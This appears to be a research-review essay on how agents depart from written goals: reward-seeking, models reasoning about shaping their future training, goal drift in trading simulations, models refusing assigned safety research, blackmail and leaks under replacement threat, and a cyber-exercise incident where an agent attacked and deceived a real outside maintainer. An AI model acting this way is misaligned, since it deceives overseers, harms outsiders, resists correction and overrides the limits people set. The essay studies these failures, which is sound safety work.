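In a single environment, ordinary skill catches up with reward-seeking early, and most of the updates don't strengthen reward-seeking. With 100 environments, the model starts unskilled in each one, and the advantages of reward-seeking add up. The calculation assumes that ordinary skills don't transfer between environments at all. If they did, they would catch up sooner.

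*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework in several reinforcement learning setups.

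This prediction is worrying for agent loops because developers train models in many environments to make them good at following new instructions. But reading the goal text and doing what it asks also works across environments, so variety alone can't favor satisfying the grader over following the text. A preference for the grader has to come from cases where the two conflict, such as tests that accept a faulty fix, or from the grader being easier to satisfy. Commenters on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic generalizes widely without being reward-seeking, and that if thinking about reward only works once the model has the local skills, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile.

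Not every reward-seeker would behave badly in a new situation. According to *Physics of RL*, it might do what a good grader would reward if there were one, which could lead it to do what its developers intended. Training can also improve a model's aims. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas that the training did not cover. But a skilled reward-seeker would also do well on many such benchmarks. To rule out reward-seeking, the tests would have to include situations in which the model predicts that the grader will reward the wrong answer.

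### Reasoning about future training

A model that protects an aim from training needs to think beyond the current reward. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found explicit reasoning of this kind in ordinary behavioral tests. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its outputs for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in the future. Højmark and Newman had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

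They call this "update-aware reasoning". It bears on two of the three conditions for deceptive alignment, since the model recognized that training might select among its behaviors and, at least in that piece of reasoning, gave weight to what happened after an update. It didn't meet the definition because GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared, whereas a deceptive model protects goals that differ from theirs. But the same reasoning would work for protecting those goals too. If the booking model had a bias toward one railway company, it could choose tickets fairly whenever it suspected training, so that training would leave the bias alone.

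Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused training, its researchers sometimes struggled to tell from a model's reasoning whether it thought it was in an evaluation. A model could also recognize an evaluation but misjudge what it rewards, for example by deciding that a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions gives credit for obeying them.

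### How an agent might reinterpret its goal

An agent could also start without a hidden aim and arrive at one by thinking. Seth Herd argues that a capable agent may keep asking why it follows requests and find an answer its developers didn't intend. This resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment. In their example, a robot wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. In another version, a model behaves well because it has thought only of a simple strategy for its goal, and it stops behaving well once it has run long enough to find a complicated one.

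Herd's agent need not have had such a definite goal. Training may have given it several unranked dispositions, such as following instructions, being helpful and earning approval, which lead to the same behavior on ordinary tasks. An agent may then rank them when it reasons about what it is ultimately for. Højmark and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which one o3 checkpoint did this and identified evaluators and graders as its highest priority, above the user's instructions. Other models might rank the user first, and one transcript isn't enough to tell how stable either ranking would be.

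Such a conclusion matters more if the loop carries it from one session to the next. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of reaching a new interpretation of its goal in any one session. If every session starts afresh, about one session in a thousand goes wrong. If the agent writes the conclusion in its notes and later sessions accept it, the chance that the agent has adopted it by the end of 1,000 sessions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. People could find the conclusion by reading the notes, but not by reading only the goal file, where the original sentence would be unchanged.

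### Weaker premises in the case for written goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that written goals make agents safer relies partly on the premise that the language model does not know its outputs drive an agent. The evidence from o3, GLM-5.3 and the Claude models weakens this premise more than any other, because these models sometimes reasoned about, or internally represented, the process that evaluates them. Such a model can have an idea of which answers will serve an aim, even if it had no long-term plan when the run began.

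In most loops, the weights still stay fixed while the agent runs, but this offers less protection than it seemed to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini inferred from this that a model with a long-term plan would have to leave notes in the agent's memory. If developers later train on the agent's transcripts, however, its behavior today can influence the next version's weights without leaving any suspicious note. GLM-5.3 reasoned about this route, but that doesn't show that it could steer its own training, or how well any model could.

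People can still read whatever the agent stores, but they may learn less from it about why the agent acted. A learned preference for the grader's approval is in the weights, so it is present on every call. The activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in episodes where the text contained none. An o3 checkpoint that broke a promise might leave a record showing only that it completed the task.

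This evidence gives little reason to doubt that models can interpret a written goal with common sense. The o3 checkpoint that gave an even number evidently understood what "odd" meant. Clearer goal text can help a scorer that confuses vouchers with refunds, but it helps much less if the scorer knows the difference and expects a higher reward for choosing the voucher.

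## How closely agents keep to the goal they are given

When an agent ignores its written goal, or pursues it in a way its owner would never accept, the failure can start in four places. Unlike the four gaps between intention and action, these differ in what someone would have to fix:

| Where the failure starts | How the train loop could fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The goal doesn't mention that the traveler is bringing a bicycle | a better goal text |
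| The reading | After twenty trips on which speed mattered, the agent books the fastest train out of habit | restating the goal or clearing the record |
| The model's own tendencies | The agent understands the request but claims a student discount that the traveler isn't entitled to | different training, or checks outside the model |
| Someone else's edit | A colleague changes "cheapest" to "first-class" | control over who can change the file |

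A failure can have several of these sources. Experimenters can partly separate them by changing the text, the record or the model one at a time.

### Drift over long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal as a task goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm where an agent managed a stock portfolio. The agent's written goal was either to maximize profits or to "minimize the carbon emissions caused by the companies in the portfolio", and the two goals required different stocks. The agent then received news articles and emails that favored the other goal, such as complaints from stakeholders or reports of more successful competitors. Once it began to shift toward that goal, it also received articles praising its new direction. None of the messages included an instruction to change its goal.

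The main score compares each agent with the same agent under no pressure:

```
drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure
      − share of budget invested in line with the goal, under pressure
        (or 0, if the difference is negative)
```

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for 30 steps, with 20 runs per setting. They scored each agent by how much less of its budget it put into the right stocks under pressure than when left alone, so a drop from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did worst on the profit goal, both scoring above 0.9. This means that under pressure they invested less than a tenth of their budget in line with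 that goal.

Part of this drift came from the wording of the goal. A plain instruction to maximize profits doesn't specify whether a fund manager should ignore the fund's own stakeholders. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt added "your one and only goal is to maximize profits" and an instruction to disregard emissions completely. A similar addition to the emissions goal had the same effect.

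The models' own tendencies also contributed. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and messages that appealed to these qualities influenced the agents more than blunt demands did. Such a message might argue that higher profits would help pension funds.

Clear text was less effective when the agent had to change course. In another setting, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to its real goal, low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. All the models were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy them, even though the prompt told them to sell those stocks.

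To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure, so distance from the goal text was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. This suggests that the agents were continuing whatever pattern they found in the record, even though the goal text was still in the prompt. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

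### Inherited drift

Newer models drift much less under the same pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Given an explicit profit goal, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini run the portfolio for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and let a newer model take over for 10 more. They measured drift by what the agent held at each step:

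```
drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget
```

An agent with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones again scores 0.2, but here it can return to zero by correcting its portfolio. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further from the goal after taking over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

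GPT-5-mini recovered well when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but struggled to recover when the prompt left this out. Some of this model's apparent drift was therefore a reasonable response to an ambiguous instruction.

Drift can carry over in any loop that passes a record from one model or session to the next, but this varies with the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the most serious cases first. After taking over from a drifting agent, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift from the insurance rule. The other models largely kept to the rule, which is worrying for anyone who hoped they would question it.

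In another experiment, Menon and colleagues applied the change test for an objective to agents that were already running. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the original prompt to make low emissions the goal, so the old goal remained only in the record of the model's earlier actions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually did too. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue profit, as did Qwen3-235B. In those two agents, the explicit written goal was no longer the objective that determined what they bought.

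Agents may also receive two written goals at once. When a system prompt asked for profit and a user message immediately afterward asked for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually followed the user. Whether following the user is a failure is debatable, since the agent may be meant to serve that user. Results on this test also predicted resistance to drift poorly, since Qwen3-235B did fairly well on it but badly on several others.

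### Ability that agents leave unused

An agent can fall short of its goal without pursuing a different one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) examines how fully models use their abilities toward a given goal. It aims to separate skill from the willingness to use it, because a low score on a task may only mean that the model lacks a necessary skill.

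For the train task, suppose an agent correctly judges whether a ticket is refundable 95% of the time when this is all it has to do, and never makes a mistake comparing prices. If its errors are independent, it should judge all four tickets correctly 0.95^4 ≈ 81% of the time, and so book the right one at least that often. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, it is not using all of its ability, perhaps because it doesn't open the refund rules for every ticket.

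Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Their results are from early 2025. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but task success alone doesn't show whether they now use more of their ability or have just become more capable.

A model may also decline the goal openly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for sabotage by coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. AISI confirmed no sabotage in four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to work on safety research they had been assigned. The refusals came from the models' own tendencies and, unlike unused ability, were easy for the person assigning the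 task to notice.

### When the goal meets an obstacle

An agent can pursue its goal too hard. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models as autonomous agents inside fictional companies. When they faced obstacles to their goals, models from every major developer in the study were at least sometimes willing to cause harm, for example by blackmailing someone or leaking company secrets.

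In some of the experiments' scenarios, the company's new direction conflicted with the agent's assigned goal. In others, the company planned to replace the agent. Either alone could lead to harmful behavior, but the behavior may have a different source in each case.

If the people in charge have changed their minds about the goal, an agent that acts against them may be sticking to the original text. If the agent resists when it faces only the threat of replacement, the written goal is a weaker explanation, particularly if the new agent would pursue the same goal. The model might have learned to preserve itself, or it might be continuing a story in which an AI resists replacement.

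Removing the goal text only partly separates these explanations, because any harm that continued could still come from something else in the prompt, such as how the scenario presents the replacement. The scenarios were also artificial, so they show what models could do under pressure more than how often they would do it in real use.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an agent acted against real people while pursuing an assigned goal. In a security exercise, AISI had instructed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network and submit it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In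 the most serious run, it tried to compromise an outside software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

A model in cyber tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) used deception, although nobody had told it to. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Some of the exercises were misconfigured, but this didn't fully explain what the model did.

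The task description listed the networks to enter and several systems to leave alone. It didn't mention the maintainer, so the incident might seem to have been caused by an incomplete description. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. Like many long-running agents, Mythos 5 had continued from a summary of its earlier work, which called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this with neutral wording and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the authorized targets.

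With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The order therefore had a large effect, but the clarifications had almost none, even though they should have been enough for a careful agent. A model might have given the order more weight if it had been in the user's instructions instead of the summary.

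A misreading doesn't fully explain the behavior either. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the situation directly, after about four clarifications it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it often attacked anyway when it resumed the same task.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was part of the simulation were also suspiciously one-sided. For example, it sometimes treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favoring the conclusion that would let the model continue. The model made more of these arguments as the attack went on, although the new evidence mostly pointed away from a simulation. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and thought the motive was probably to complete the assigned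 task, but acknowledged that this was hard to establish.

Mythos 5 seems to have been too devoted to one part of its assignment. It was looking for a route to the flag, and the investigation gives little reason to suppose that it wanted something unrelated, such as influence or money. But the assignment also included limits, and the model gave them very little weight. It acted as if its objective were "get the flag, whatever the harm to other people", which nobody had written down. In that sense its criterion differed from the written one, although no separate hidden goal is needed to explain the attack.

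It is less clear where that criterion came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion allows them to finish. A desire to satisfy a grader could produce the same actions as a desire to finish tasks, and telling the two apart would require an experiment like the one on o3. After four other security incidents, Anthropic examined its training data and found some biased reasoning, but such reasoning did not become more frequent during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

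In one of those four incidents, which had a different cause, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the task, and the prompt didn't say which systems were in scope. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model proceeded much less often. Clearer instructions would therefore have helped considerably, though the model was still reckless not to check. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in these incidents.

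### Results for newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises that tempted them to attack outsiders:

| Model | Attempted to carry out the attack | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
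| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might act differently when an attack is easier.

The low rates for the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret. These models suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. They may have become better at respecting limits, better at recognizing tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks were still outside the limits of its task.

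The rates also depend on the scenario. In Anthropic's recreations of several incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one test, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. These rates are much higher than the models' rates in AISI's exercises. Neither set of results estimates how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

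### Goals that other people can change

Even an agent that follows its goal text perfectly can do the wrong thing if someone else has changed the text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal assistant. The agents could modify any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Each shared a chat server with its owner, and in some cases with other people and agents.

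If an agent can edit its own goal file, anyone who can persuade it to do so can change the goal without direct access to the file. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a related case in which an outsider's message led an OpenClaw agent to alter its long-term memory without telling its user. The entry was not the agent's goal, but such an entry may affect many future decisions if the loop includes the agent's memory in later prompts.

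In this case the failure is that the wrong person was able to choose the goal. The text, the agent's reading of it and the model's tendencies may all look normal afterwards. For example, if that person changes "cheapest" to "first-class" and the agent books a first-class seat, the agent passes the change test.

It is safer to keep the goal text where the agent and outsiders can't write to it, and to have the code check who requested any change. Ordinary access controls can protect the goal because it is stored outside the weights, unlike an aim the model learned in training. Making the model less responsive to edits would be a poor remedy. The two trading agents that kept pursuing profit after their prompt changed would have resisted a malicious edit, but they also ignored a legitimate one.

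### What behavior reveals about internal structure

These experiments are relevant to the objective clause because they can show whether a written goal controls an agent's choices. If an agent violates a limit that it can state correctly when asked, a lack of understanding alone does not explain the violation.

The experiments by Arike and colleagues provide little evidence about whether agents meet the search requirement in the definition of a mesa-optimizer. The researchers explicitly treated their agents as if they had goals, because this helps predict behavior, and made no claims about what happened inside the models. They studied only goals given in the prompt, not any the models might have learned in training.

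The uncertainty remains even when a model explains its own reasoning. After its first review of the security incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company later regretted making such a strong claim based on what the model had written. In the replays, stronger evidence that the targets were real hardly changed Mythos 5's actions until the evidence became unambiguous. Measurements of the model's activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Such measurements can provide information that behavior can't, which is why Arghal and colleagues combined the two in their study of grid-walking agents.

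The trading experiments show that good behavior can be misleading evidence of search. Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent under steady pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its earlier choices. If its first purchases were right, it could score zero drift for 30 steps without comparing any stocks.
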